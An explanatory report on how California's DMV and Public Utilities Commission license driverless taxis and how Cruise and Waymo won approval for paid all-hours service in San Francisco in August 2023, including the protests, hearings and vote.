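# Permits for driverless taxis in San Francisco: how California decides, and the Cruise and Waymo cases

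## How California licenses driverless taxis

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries passengers for hire. Some robotaxis have a safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle who can take over the driving. A driverless robotaxi has no safety driver, although remote staff may still assist it. A company needs permission from two state agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads and under what conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, or simply the Commission) licenses companies that carry passengers for hire.

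Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, both went through this process in San Francisco, and both cases led to public dispute. In August 2023 the Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours. That October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and Cruise withdrew its service from the state, while Waymo kept operating.

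### Why a company needs two permissions

The two permissions rest on different laws. In 2012 the state legislature passed SB 1298, which added section 38750 to the Vehicle Code. That section requires a manufacturer to get the DMV's approval before it runs a self-driving vehicle on public roads, and requires the DMV to write the rules it considers necessary for safe operation. The Commission's authority is older. It comes from the state constitution and the Passenger Charter-party Carriers Act, which treats carrying people for money on public roads as a business that affects the public interest. Charter-party carriers are firms that carry passengers by prior arrangement, such as limousine companies and robotaxi companies.

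A manufacturer that wants to carry passengers first gets a permit from the DMV, then applies for a charter-party permit, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, a 2025 draft for a new round of robotaxi rules.

The DMV deals with manufacturers and the vehicles they build, while the Commission deals with carriers and their passengers. The distinction is easy to miss because in 2025 every self-driving carrier listed by the Commission built, owned and ran its own fleet. Three manufacturers then had the DMV's approval for commercial use: Waymo; Nuro, which ran delivery vehicles; and Mercedes-Benz, which sold private buyers a system that drives in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over. Of these, only Waymo carried passengers as a business, so only Waymo needed the Commission's permission.

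The DMV does not count a car as autonomous if it only assists a human driver and needs that driver's constant attention. The Commission's robotaxi programs do not cover such a car either, because their self-driving permits depend on a DMV permit. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new cars and oversees recalls. The DMV requires applicants to certify that their cars meet those standards or show a federal exemption.

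### From the first test to a deployment permit

California's DMV takes a manufacturer through three phases: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment (operation beyond testing). Its press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 28, 2026) announced new entry requirements. A maker of light vehicles (those under 10,001 pounds, including any ordinary car) must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and present a structured safety case. For heavy vehicles, the requirement is 500,000 miles.

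A company that wants to sell rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco must test its car under controlled conditions before taking it onto a public street. These conditions have to imitate the car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of places, hours, speeds, road types and weather in which the California DMV approves it to drive itself. The ODD matters at every later step. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the half of the 2026 rules that covers trials, then requires the company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, describe its safety case and pay a $3,600 fee, which covers ten cars and twenty test drivers. The company must also name each driver. A test driver needs three years with a valid license, a nearly clean record and no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years, and has to sit at the wheel, watch the road and be able to take over at once. Members of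 the public may ride along, but the company may not take money from them.

After 50,000 miles in self-driving mode with a safety driver on board, on public roads throughout the ODD, the company may apply to remove the driver, though rides are still free at this stage. It submits its mileage and, for the past year, its system failures, the crash reports it sent to NHTSA and its episodes of hard braking. It certifies that the car can handle its ODD with nobody at the wheel and that remote staff can reach both the car and its passengers. It also describes how the car comes to a controlled stop when something breaks, and writes a plan telling police and fire crews how to deal with the car. The 2026 rules added a good deal on dealing with emergency crews. The company must notify the local authorities in writing of the roads, days and hours, starting date and number of cars, and send the DMV a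 copy, but the DMV does not require the city's agreement.

Deployment makes a business possible, because the DMV's definition covers carrying people for a fee. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles, this time under the company's driverless testing permit. The law firm Covington calculates that the phases total at least 100,000 miles before driverless commercial service. The company must supply data on miles, crashes and hard braking. It must also report immobilizations, which are cases in the past year when a driverless car stopped in an active traffic lane and could not go on until a human drove or retrieved it. It certifies that it designed the car to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, that the car stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision, and that the car cannot drive itself outside the ODD.

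The application fee for a deployment permit is $3,275. The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company whether the application is complete, and 30 more to list deficiencies in a complete one. An application expires if it still doesn't meet the requirements a year after filing. Before approving an application for a car with no driver, the DMV must also publish a notice and wait 30 days. A deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, while a testing permit lasts two years.

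### The safety case and the rules it replaced

Mileage alone proves little about safety, because fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day reach 50,000 miles in ten days and may well not encounter a rare hazard in that time. The safety case is a more demanding requirement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The DMV requires the manufacturer to argue that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The argument must cover functional safety (what happens when a part fails), the safety of the intended function (whether a system that works as designed can still misjudge the road), risks specific to machine learning, cybersecurity, and daily operations.

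Fourteen more specific elements fall under these headings. They include the company's expected fleet size, its testing for dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified, the communication delay between a car and its remote staff, and the company's procedure for finding the root cause of an incident.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so the agency lets manufacturers choose their standards but requires them to explain the choice. It asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of it, since the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV may bring in outside experts and ask for more information, and the company signs its submissions under penalty of perjury. Some manufacturers and other commenters still thought the requirement too broad. According to Covington,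 they objected that the DMV's definition of a safety case went further than the industry's own, such as the one in the UL 4600 standard, but the DMV rejected the objection.

The DMV must approve a deployment application if the company has supplied everything required and has tested enough to satisfy the agency that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that phrase. The earlier text required the DMV to be satisfied that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The newer test is easier to apply honestly, since no car on a public road is free of risk, but it lets the agency judge how much risk is acceptable.

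Before April 2026, the DMV set no minimum mileage for a deployment permit. A manufacturer filed a summary of its testing in the ODD, which covered the miles it had driven on roads and tracks, its methods, and the collisions that had hurt someone or caused more than $1,000 of damage. It had to submit a safety assessment only if it had already published one. During testing, companies also reported "disengagements", which meant every time the self-driving mode turned off, even when a test driver had taken over as a routine precaution. The DMV dropped those reports because they gave it no meaningful insight into safety. A company with cautious test drivers could easily look worse than one with careless drivers. The DMV now collects monthly reports of malfunctions that made the test driver step in.

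According to the California DMV, the new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, the day it announced them, but some parts started later. Several duties toward emergency crews began on July 1, and monthly reports from test fleets on system failures and immobilizations became compulsory in late August, 120 days after the rules took effect. Waymo and Cruise won their 2023 approvals under the older rules, which required neither a minimum mileage nor a safety case.

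### The Commission's four programs

The DMV's permit lets a company operate the car commercially on the road. To carry passengers, the company also needs the charter-party permit, whose rules long predate robotaxis. The carrier must take only prearranged rides, operate under names on file with the Commission, list its vehicles, keep records and answer complaints.

In 2018 the Commission let charter-party carriers add self-driving test cars to their vehicle lists in two pilot programs, one with a safety driver and one without. Companies could not charge fares in either program, and each car first had to operate for 30 days under the matching DMV permit. By October 2020, seven companies, including Waymo and Cruise, had joined the pilot with safety drivers, according to the draft text of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless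 Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020). Together they had reported a little over 600,000 autonomous miles in seven quarters. No company had a permit for the driverless pilot.

The Commission adopted the final decision later that year as D.20-11-046 and modified it in 2021. This is the Deployment Decision, which sets the requirements for self-driving service with fares. It added two programs to the pilots. ("Drivered" is the Commission's word for a car with a safety driver.)

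| Program | Safety driver in the car | Fares | Shared rides | DMV permit it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | No | Testing with a safety driver |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | Yes | Deployment |

A company can hold several of these permissions at once. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC's Application* (2023) lists three that Waymo held before the vote. In San Francisco, it could charge for rides with a safety driver and offer free rides without one. In parts of Los Angeles and around Mountain View, it could offer free rides with a safety driver. To charge for driverless rides, it needed the Driverless Deployment authorization.

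### What the Commission requires for a driverless fare

The applicant needs a charter-party permit in good standing and an active DMV deployment permit. After the DMV issues its permit, the company must operate at least one car representative of its fleet on California roads for 30 days. The company attests that it has done this and attaches a statement and a map of the DMV-approved operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive themselves. It must also explain how it will tell passengers that the car has no driver and how they can accept or decline the ride.

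The largest document is the Passenger Safety Plan, in which the company tells the Commission how it will protect passengers in driverless cars. The Deployment Decision requires it to cover eight topics:

- the risks of riding with no driver in the vehicle;
- the risks of sharing a driverless ride, including assault and harassment, if the company offers shared rides;
- unsafe situations inside or outside the car, such as hostile people;
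- how passengers learn about the technology and the safety procedures;
- how passengers find the right car and get in and out safely;
- how passengers reach the company during a ride and get a prompt, complete answer;
- how the company collects, answers and keeps comments and complaints;
- how all of this works for every passenger, including people with limited mobility, impaired vision or other disabilities.

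Commission staff check whether the application is complete, and whether the plan is complete and reasonable for the proposed service. Waymo did not propose shared rides, so its plan could leave them out. Among other things, the plan described roof lights that help riders find the car and warn other road users of a pickup. It also described a procedure for unplanned stops, which often happen in a traffic lane.

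None of these requirements makes a company show that its cars have stayed below some number of crashes or blocked lanes. In the Deployment Decision, the Commission declined to set targets and chose instead to collect data through quarterly reports on matters such as pickup locations, wheelchair-accessible rides and service to poorer neighborhoods. It said it might revisit targets once the industry was more mature. In principle, a company whose cars often held up traffic could still meet every Commission requirement, as long as the DMV left its permit in place. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change the Commission's requirements, although the Commission proposed changes of its own that year.

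### Advice letters, protests and resolutions

The company files all this as an advice letter, a written request to the Commission, which sorts such letters into tiers. Commission staff can approve some Tier 2 letters on their own when the request only applies existing rules. An application to charge fares for driverless rides is a Tier 3 letter, which needs a vote of the commissioners.

Anyone may protest or respond within 20 days, and the company may reply. Staff then draft a resolution, the document the commissioners vote on, and publish it for at least 30 days of review. The process can take much longer than these periods. Waymo's application, for example, took almost eight months. Waymo filed it on December 12, 2022. Staff moved the protest deadline from January 2 to January 10 because of the holidays, and then to January 30 because San Francisco's transport agencies asked for more time.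 Staff published the draft resolution on May 11, 2023, and the commissioners voted on August 10.

A protest has to stay within narrow grounds. It may not reopen a question that an earlier Commission order has settled or rest purely on objections to policy. San Francisco's agencies protested Waymo's letter, but staff ruled that the protest failed on both counts and treated it as a response. The Commission discussed the city's arguments anyway, but it answered most of them by saying that a critic who finds the requirements too weak has to seek new ones in a rulemaking, the separate and usually slower procedure in which the Commission writes general rules. An applicant who meets the existing requirements is therefore in a strong position, even when the commissioners have doubts about those requirements. In the Waymo resolution, they wrote that their reporting rules might not give them enough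 information to judge safety problems as they emerged.

The Commission can investigate a carrier after approving it, and can change, suspend or revoke its authorization. If the DMV suspends or revokes the carrier's DMV permit, the carrier automatically loses its place in the Commission's deployment program until that permit is back in force.

### Who sets the hours and the service area

The DMV determines the hours when driverless taxis may operate, since its definition of an operational design domain (ODD) includes time of day. The Commission's 2023 vote, often described as the moment robotaxis went "24/7" in San Francisco, allowed companies to charge fares at all hours. Waymo's ODD already covered all of San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, day and night, in rain and fog. Cruise's first ODD for driverless fares covered only certain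 parts of San Francisco in the late evening.

Under the 2026 rules, a company has to return to the DMV before it makes any of seven changes: a new level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, a new area, the lifting of a restriction on a condition such as fog, a new vehicle model, or different days or hours. It updates its safety case, and for a light vehicle it has to show at least 25,000 miles of testing across the ODD it wants. The DMV can also shrink an ODD, and since 2026 the rules have listed targeted restrictions it can use to do so.

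San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to keep Waymo out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps. The Commission said it would not alter Waymo's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars may drive themselves, or limit the number of cars, because the DMV has authority over the vehicles' technical ability to drive safely. This was partly a choice, since the same resolution cites a broad statute that lets the Commission do whatever is "necessary and convenient" to supervise charter-party carriers. The Commission was constrained by its own Deployment Decision, which requires the company to submit a DMV-approved ODD and does not provide for expanding service in stages.

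A company therefore needs two approvals to offer paid service at all hours. The DMV must first include those hours in the company's ODD, and the Commission must then allow the company to charge for rides within it. Before August 2023, Waymo had only the first of these approvals for driverless rides, so it could carry a passenger across San Francisco at 3 a.m. with nobody at the wheel but could not charge for the ride.

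### What a city may do

California cities cannot grant or refuse permits for driverless taxis. In 2023 the Los Angeles Department of Transportation asked the Commission to give cities permitting authority over robotaxis, so that they could decide how many operated and where, and set performance standards. The Commission replied that state law gives it the power to regulate passenger carriers and that it would not delegate that power.

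Cities keep the power to enforce the Vehicle Code and local ordinances against robotaxis, as they do against other cars, but an officer who stops a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to hold responsible. Since July 1, 2026, the officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which, as Covington notes, has 72 hours to respond. The 2026 rules also let local emergency officials temporarily order robotaxis out of an area.

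Beyond that, a city can protest an advice letter, comment on a draft resolution and take part in a rulemaking, as any member of the public can. Airports are the exception, because a charter-party carrier needs an airport's authorization to serve it, and San Francisco owns its international airport.

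## How Cruise and Waymo won all-hours service

Before the approvals of August 10, 2023, Cruise ran a small paid service at night and asked to expand it, while Waymo offered free driverless rides and asked to charge for them across the whole city at once.

### Fares with a safety driver

On February 28, 2022, the Commission issued Cruise and Waymo Drivered Deployment permits, which let them charge for rides in self-driving cars in California for the first time, with a safety driver in the car. Both had previously carried passengers for free. The Commission let a company in good standing convert its pilot permit into one that allowed paid rides.

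The CPUC (2022) set different terms for the two companies. Cruise could charge for rides on selected streets in San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at speeds up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could charge in designated parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at any hour, at up to 65 miles per hour. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain, and both could let strangers share a ride. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma called the permits "an important and measured step" toward commercial service. Less than eighteen months later, she cast the only vote against letting the companies charge for driverless rides at all hours.

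### Cruise's first thirty driverless cars

By then Cruise had applied to charge for rides without a safety driver. It filed a Tier 3 advice letter on November 5, 2021, and the Commission approved it on June 2, 2022. Cruise became the first company in the state allowed to charge for driverless rides.

The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) approved Cruise's proposal to run up to 30 electric cars on selected San Francisco streets, outside the dense downtown core, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles per hour. The cars could not operate in heavy rain or heavy fog, and the CPUC press release on the permit also listed heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. They had to keep out of lanes with light rail, and they could cross the path of a streetcar or cable car only at crossings controlled by a stop sign or signal. Cruise did not propose shared rides.

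Twenty organizations and individuals wrote in support of the application. Disability Rights California protested that Cruise offered no wheelchair-accessible cars, and San Francisco's transport agencies objected that Cruise's cars stopped in traffic lanes to pick people up. The Commission rejected the protest because the Deployment Decision required no specific accessibility measures. It took the complaint about pickups more seriously. A passenger who gets out in a traffic lane may have to cross the path of cyclists and other cars to reach the curb, and collision records do not include near misses.

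The Commission had very little evidence to measure this risk. Self-driving cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles in its pilot programs, and Cruise accounted for less than 1 percent of that. In slides prepared for the vote, Commission staff described the safety effects of robotaxis, good and bad, as "uncertain at this time" (CPUC, 2022).

The limits on the service made up for some of the missing evidence. Traffic is lighter at night, and the chosen streets kept the cars away from trains. Given these limits, the low speed limit, the ban on driving in bad weather and Cruise's own procedures, the Commission concluded that the risks of Cruise's proposed service were small enough to accept. It did not claim to know whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers.

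Since the approval depended on the limits, the Commission made them hard to change. If Cruise wanted different hours, a larger area, new types of road, a different speed range or different weather conditions, it had to submit a new Passenger Safety Plan in a Tier 2 advice letter and wait for staff to approve it. Cruise and several of its supporters asked the Commission to drop this rule. Cruise argued that the requirement was new and didn't benefit passengers. The Commission replied that the Deployment Decision already required a new plan for any change that would "materially affect" the old one, and that it was only specifying which changes did.

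San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles asked the Commission to make Cruise file a new letter before it expanded its fleet beyond 30 cars. The Commission agreed that a larger fleet could affect safety, but declined because the Deployment Decision did not require a letter for adding cars. Cruise promised to consult staff about its growth. The figure of 30 therefore described Cruise's plans at the time and did not limit its fleet.

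Four commissioners approved the resolution. The fifth, John Reynolds, who had been a lawyer at Cruise, recused himself.

### The requests of December 2022

Waymo filed its Tier 3 letter on December 12, 2022, asking for its first permit to charge for driverless rides. Cruise followed on December 16 with a Tier 2 letter, as the June resolution required. It asked to charge for driverless rides in all of San Francisco, at any time of day, at up to 35 miles per hour. According to Tech Brew (2023), the larger area included steep hills and roundabouts that Cruise's paid service had avoided.

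Waymo was asking for a greater change in legal status than Cruise, a larger territory and much higher speeds. San Francisco wanted the Commission to introduce paid service in stages. Waymo replied that the narrow terms on which Cruise had started were irrelevant to its own application, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023).

Commission staff sent Cruise's Tier 2 letter to the commissioners instead of deciding it themselves. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the letter raised "policy concerns and substantive issues" that called for a vote. Much of the resolution deals with larger fleets, unplanned stops in traffic and cars that had driven into emergency scenes. The commission also expresses particular concern about stops near light rail. San Francisco has more than 400 light-rail crossings with only passive controls, such as stop or yield signs, and Cruise's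 first permit had kept its cars off such crossings.

Cruise was in effect asking the Commission to remove most of the limits the Commission had relied on six months earlier. Its updated safety plan covered pickups and driving near transit and rail in more detail, and described a feature that let passengers share their trip's progress with family or friends. The Commission also considered Cruise's record. The company had reported five collisions under its driverless fare permit since June 2022, none with injuries. That record covered only night hours on selected streets, although Cruise was also gaining experience from free driverless rides in the rest of the city.

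Both requests drew far more written support than opposition. Cruise's letter received 39 supportive responses and Waymo's 38, many of them from business groups and disability organizations. Each also received a protest from San Francisco and critical responses from the Los Angeles Department of Transportation and the California Transit Association, which wanted slower expansion and better data. Staff published draft approvals of both requests on May 11, 2023.

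### Two postponed votes

The commissioners were to vote at the end of June. In the days before the meeting, unions representing San Francisco's firefighters, police officers and deputy sheriffs wrote to the Commission to oppose the expansion. The day before the meeting, the Commission took the item off the agenda for "further review", Tech Brew reported, and moved it to July 13.

The Commission then postponed the vote again, to August 10. It told the local television station KGO that a commissioner had asked for the delay, but gave no reason, according to Curry (2023), in *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco*. Pete Bigelow, a reporter at *Automotive News*, suspected that the companies had not supplied enough data. In June, neither company had been able to give the Commission figures on "minimal risk conditions", the controlled stops that a self-driving car makes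 when it cannot safely continue. A Cruise manager had said that many such stops were trivial. Waymo's representative had said that the company had no data in the Commission's proposed form and would have to develop it. Both companies objected to the delay, and Waymo said that every day of it had "critical impacts on road safety".

On July 26 Shiroma called a hearing on driverless cars and emergency crews. In the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Setting Status Conference/All Party Meeting* (2023), she cited a mass shooting in the Mission District on June 9, after which a Cruise car had allegedly stopped on a road that emergency crews may have been trying to use. She noted that Cruise and the crews might have different accounts of what happened. Her questions to the companies were practical ones:

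- How often had their driverless cars stopped unexpectedly, and why?
- How often had those stops impeded emergency crews?
- What could remote staff do to move a stopped car, and how long did it take?
- How many local police officers and firefighters had the companies trained?

Shiroma held the hearing as part of the Commission's rulemaking on passenger carriers, separately from the two permit requests. The answers could help the Commission decide whether to revise the Deployment Decision, but they did not change the requirements Cruise and Waymo had to meet that August. Staff had already placed both approvals on the agenda for the vote three days after the hearing.

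### The hearing of August 7

Cruise opened by arguing that its critics had misunderstood the vote. Prashanthi Raman, its vice president for government affairs, told the commissioners they were deciding whether Cruise could charge for all of its rides instead of some, not how many cars it could run. She said the DMV had already settled that by giving Cruise a permit to operate at full scale in San Francisco.

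The CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) records each company's count of unexpected stops. Cruise reported 177 cases between January 1 and July 18 in which field staff had to go out to a stuck car, over almost 2.1 million driverless miles in the city. Waymo reported 58 between January 1 and June 30. These totals are a poor basis for comparing the companies, because Waymo counted only stops during trips with a member of the public on board, and Cruise had a passenger in the car in just 26 of its 177 cases. Even 26 and 58 are not quite comparable, since the companies used different definitions and periods, and Waymo gave its mileage only as "hundreds of thousands."

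Julia Friedlander, speaking for San Francisco, raised a more basic problem with the figures. City officials and the companies had recently reviewed a handful of troubling incidents, and the companies had classed none of them as a vehicle retrieval or a minimal risk condition. A count of retrievals will miss a car that gets in a fire engine's way and then drives off on its own.

Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that her department had 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, five of them from the previous weekend. She said she was not against the technology and could see its advantages, such as the absence of drunk drivers, but that the cars were "still not ready for prime time". She also said that for years the companies had told firefighters how to deal with their cars without asking what firefighters needed, and argued that they would have no reason to listen if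 the Commission now gave them full authorization.

### The vote of August 10

The commissioners heard about six hours of public comment before they voted. Two union locals, representing electricians and janitors, supported Cruise, with which they had just signed agreements. The Teamsters, the California Labor Federation and many other unions opposed the expansion, largely because drivers stood to lose jobs.

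The Commission approved each resolution by three votes to one. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, President Alice Reynolds, Darcie Houck and John Reynolds voted in favor, Shiroma voted against, and Karen Douglas was absent. Shiroma, who had voted for Cruise's night service in 2022, had asked her colleagues to wait until November 1 so that Cruise and Waymo could explain specifically how they would keep their cars from interfering at emergency scenes.

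The majority set no limits on hours, area or fleet size beyond those in each company's DMV-approved operational design domain. They wrote that they expected the companies to be "thoughtful" about how they operated and to work with local officials, especially emergency crews. They also made both companies subject to any rules the Commission adopted later. At the meeting, the commissioners asked staff to report back in three months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the decision, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

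John Reynolds's vote caused its own dispute. He had worked at the Commission from 2013 to 2019 and as a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, before returning to the Commission. The day before the vote, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2023) demanded that he recuse himself from the Cruise decision, as he had in 2022. Reynolds replied that he had stayed out of votes on self-driving cars for his first year as a commissioner and could now use his "familiarity with this emerging technology". Bob Stern, a co-author of California's Political Reform Act of 1974, told Mission Local that Reynolds was within the law because the prohibition lasted only one year.

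Stern's answer addresses the legal point, but the critics also objected to how the vote looked. Without Reynolds, only two of the five commissioners would have voted in favor that day. Stern also dismissed the opponents' evidence as anecdotal, although his own side had a similar weakness. In the CPUC (2023) press release, Reynolds acknowledged that the Commission did not yet have the data to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, and said he believed in the cars' potential to make roads safer.

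### What the vote changed

The table shows what the Commission allowed each company to do in San Francisco immediately before and after the vote.

| Service | August 9, 2023 | August 11, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, driverless, paid | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., up to 30 mph | Whole city, all hours, up to 35 mph |
| Cruise, driverless, free | Whole city, all hours | No change |
| Cruise, with safety driver, paid | Whole city, all hours | No change |
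| Waymo, driverless, paid | Not allowed | Whole city, all hours, up to 65 mph |
| Waymo, driverless, free | Whole city, all hours | No change |
| Waymo, with safety driver, paid | Whole city, all hours | No change |

Both companies could already give free driverless rides across the city, so the vote only changed which rides they could charge for. It let Waymo charge for all its driverless rides and let Cruise extend its paid driverless rides to the daytime and the rest of the city. According to the Commission's list, the earlier limit on hours had applied only to Cruise's paid driverless rides. After the vote, Cruise still could not operate in conditions such as heavy fog or heavy rain. Press reports often made the change sound larger. Bloomberg (2023), for example, wrote that self-driving cars had previously been limited to certain hours or weather, or had needed a safety driver.

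The companies had not been using everything they were allowed. Cruise's free service covered almost the whole city, but Waymo's public service left out the northeast, as Bloomberg also reported. According to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023), Waymo said at the August 7 hearing that it had 250 cars, and Cruise said it had 300 at night and 100 during the day. An Associated Press report, TTNews' *San Francisco Approves Waymo, Cruise Operation 24/7*, instead gave Cruise's figures as 100 at night and 300 during the day. It added that Waymo was using only about 100 of its 250 cars for rides and had a waiting list of more than 100,000 people. Both reports put Cruise's fleet far above the 30 cars it had proposed in 2021.

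Six days after the vote, San Francisco (2023) asked the Commission to put Waymo's approval on hold while the city sought a rehearing, and filed a similar motion against Cruise's approval. The San Francisco City Attorney (2023) said the companies could now expand their commercial fleets immediately and without restriction. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine were skeptical because the companies could already run the same service free of charge, so the city would have to explain why charging fares would by itself lead to more cars.

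Money is the obvious explanation. A company that offers free rides loses more with every car it adds, and Cruise had lost $611 million in the second quarter of 2023, according to Consumer Watchdog. Charging fares gave both companies a commercial reason to grow, though it did not guarantee a profit. No Commission rule capped their fleets. Two weeks before the vote, Cruise's chief executive had told investors that San Francisco could handle "several thousand" of its cars. Waymo said only that it would expand "in a very measured way".

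## The case for approval

The Commission made a legal argument for letting Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at all hours. It said that both companies had met every requirement in force, and that it should not add new ones while deciding a permit application. The companies and their supporters made a practical argument that robotaxis would prevent crashes and carry people who cannot drive, so delay would also do harm. The Commission based both approvals on the legal argument, and a state appeals court upheld Waymo's approval in January 2025.

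### How the Commission reasoned

The legal argument begins with the Deployment Decision of 2020, which the Commission adopted in a formal rulemaking after considering evidence from both supporters and opponents of driverless fares. The decision left "vehicle safety", the car's ability to drive, to the DMV and kept "passenger safety", how the company protects the people it carries, for the Commission. The CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024), which rejected a later challenge from Los Angeles, gives the fullest account of this division.

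Passenger safety became one of four goals for the robotaxi programs. The others were to spread the benefits of the technology to all Californians, including people with disabilities; to improve transport, particularly in poorer communities; and to cut emissions. The Commission set no targets for any of them.

The CPUC's review of an application was narrow. It checked whether the application was complete and the Passenger Safety Plan reasonable. In Waymo's case, it praised the company's quick answers to riders' questions during trips and its procedures for handling trouble on the road. The plan is public because the CPUC wanted, in 2020, to let outsiders comment on it before approval and compare the company's conduct with it afterward. Staff therefore judged what a company promised to do, and past performance was not a condition of the permit.

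The division also explains why the Commission did not change Waymo's hours or territory. On November 9, 2022, the DMV had approved an operational design domain (ODD) that covered all of San Francisco at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars. In the Commission's view, changing it would have meant overruling the DMV on how well the cars could drive. HAAS Alert supported Waymo on condition that its cars use a system of digital warnings about road hazards. The Commission gave it much the same answer it gave the city, that it would not add technical requirements. The division does less to explain why the Commission refused to cap the fleet, since the number of cars on the street has little to do with how well each one drives.

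The Commission's rules for advice letters limited the grounds on which San Francisco could protest. An opponent may argue that the company gave faulty notice, that its request breaks a law or an earlier order, that its data contain material errors, or that the matter belongs in a formal proceeding. It may also argue that the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, but not if that would reopen a question the Commission has already settled. The city made two permitted kinds of argument, that all-hours service was unreasonable and that an advice letter was the wrong procedure, but staff ruled that its reasons in effect challenged the Deployment Decision. The resolution staff drafted rejected the protest partly because it rested on policy, which is in some tension with their earlier decision to send Cruise's request to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns.

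Los Angeles challenged the procedure in 2024, after CPUC staff had approved Waymo's expansion into parts of the city. Its transportation department quoted the CPUC's own description of advice letters, as a quick review for requests unlikely to be controversial or to raise important policy questions, and argued that robotaxis did both. The CPUC replied that an earlier order can authorize the quick procedure, and that the Deployment Decision had done so for service anywhere "in California", so no city was entitled to a new hearing each time robotaxis reached its streets. Los Angeles also wanted the CPUC to wait for a federal investigation of Waymo by NHTSA. The commissioners saw no reason to stop the service when neither NHTSA nor the DMV had done so.

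The last part of the argument for approval was that the Commission could later strengthen its requirements in a rulemaking, even for companies that already held permits. It had already started in May 2023, two weeks after staff published the draft approvals, when the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling on Development of New Data Reporting Requirements* opened work on better reports from driverless services.

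Running a permit system this way has strong advantages, because a company that meets the published requirements knows it will get its permit, and everyone with an interest in the requirements can argue about them in one place. But that argument took place before there was any driverless passenger service under the Commission's own programs, so nobody could bring evidence from it. The Commission settled its requirements in November 2020 and issued its first driverless pilot permit, to Cruise, in June 2021, according to a later CPUC document on data reporting. San Francisco's transport agencies objected to the requirements, as the SFMTA's *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* for a rehearing shows. The Commission amended the decision in 2021 but kept the program.

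### The Commission's own doubts

The commissioners approved Waymo's service but wrote that they "remain concerned about potential risks, known and unknown" as fleets grew. Besides unplanned stops, they worried about cars that let passengers out more than 18 inches from the curb. They formally found that such behavior creates hazards and sometimes breaks the Vehicle Code. They also wrote that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa", which is hard to reconcile with a review limited to passenger plans.

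The CPUC told San Francisco that its reports of blocked streets and interference with emergency crews were anecdotal and too weak to change the outcome. That may have been right, but the city had little other evidence to offer. The Commission did not yet require companies to report unplanned stops, and the companies had claimed confidentiality for parts of their quarterly reports, so the public saw only redacted versions. The DMV had also been protective of company data. When someone requested Waymo's crash records in 2021, the agency invited Waymo to seek a court order against their release, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023).

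The city had also calculated that Waymo's cars were involved in injury crashes more often than the average human driver. The Commission rejected this figure for good reasons. The figure came from six months of driving and about 1.9 million miles, which the city had scaled up to 100 million miles. The city then compared it with a national average that includes country roads as well as city streets. The figure also seemed to rest on only two crashes. In one, another car hit the Waymo from behind, and in the other, by Waymo's account, nothing touched the Waymo.

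The same caution applies to the Commission's reading of the record. The Commission was encouraged that Waymo's driverless cars had reported no injury collisions in California, but the record was too short to show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The Commission could still approve the service because its rules didn't require Waymo to show how its cars compared with human drivers.

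At one point the Commission came close to describing the approval as a way to gather evidence. San Francisco wanted a review under the California Environmental Quality Act, the state law that requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The Commission had held in 2021 that the effects of the first deployments were "far too speculative" to study. It now added that Waymo's service would produce the data needed for a review, if the law required one. This position is coherent for a small service but harder to defend for one with no limit on its size, because the effects may already be large by the time the data arrive.

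### Who supported the companies, and why

Waymo's request had 38 supporters and Cruise's had 39, including 15 organizations that wrote in support of both. Waymo's supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving, Safe Kids Worldwide, the Blinded Veterans Association, and Greenbelt Alliance and TransForm, two groups that campaign on land use and transport. Cruise's included the National Federation of the Blind, several associations of neighborhood merchants and a number of individuals, some of them with disabilities. Chambers of commerce and technology associations backed both companies. The companies found a wide range of allies, but these numbers don't measure public opinion.

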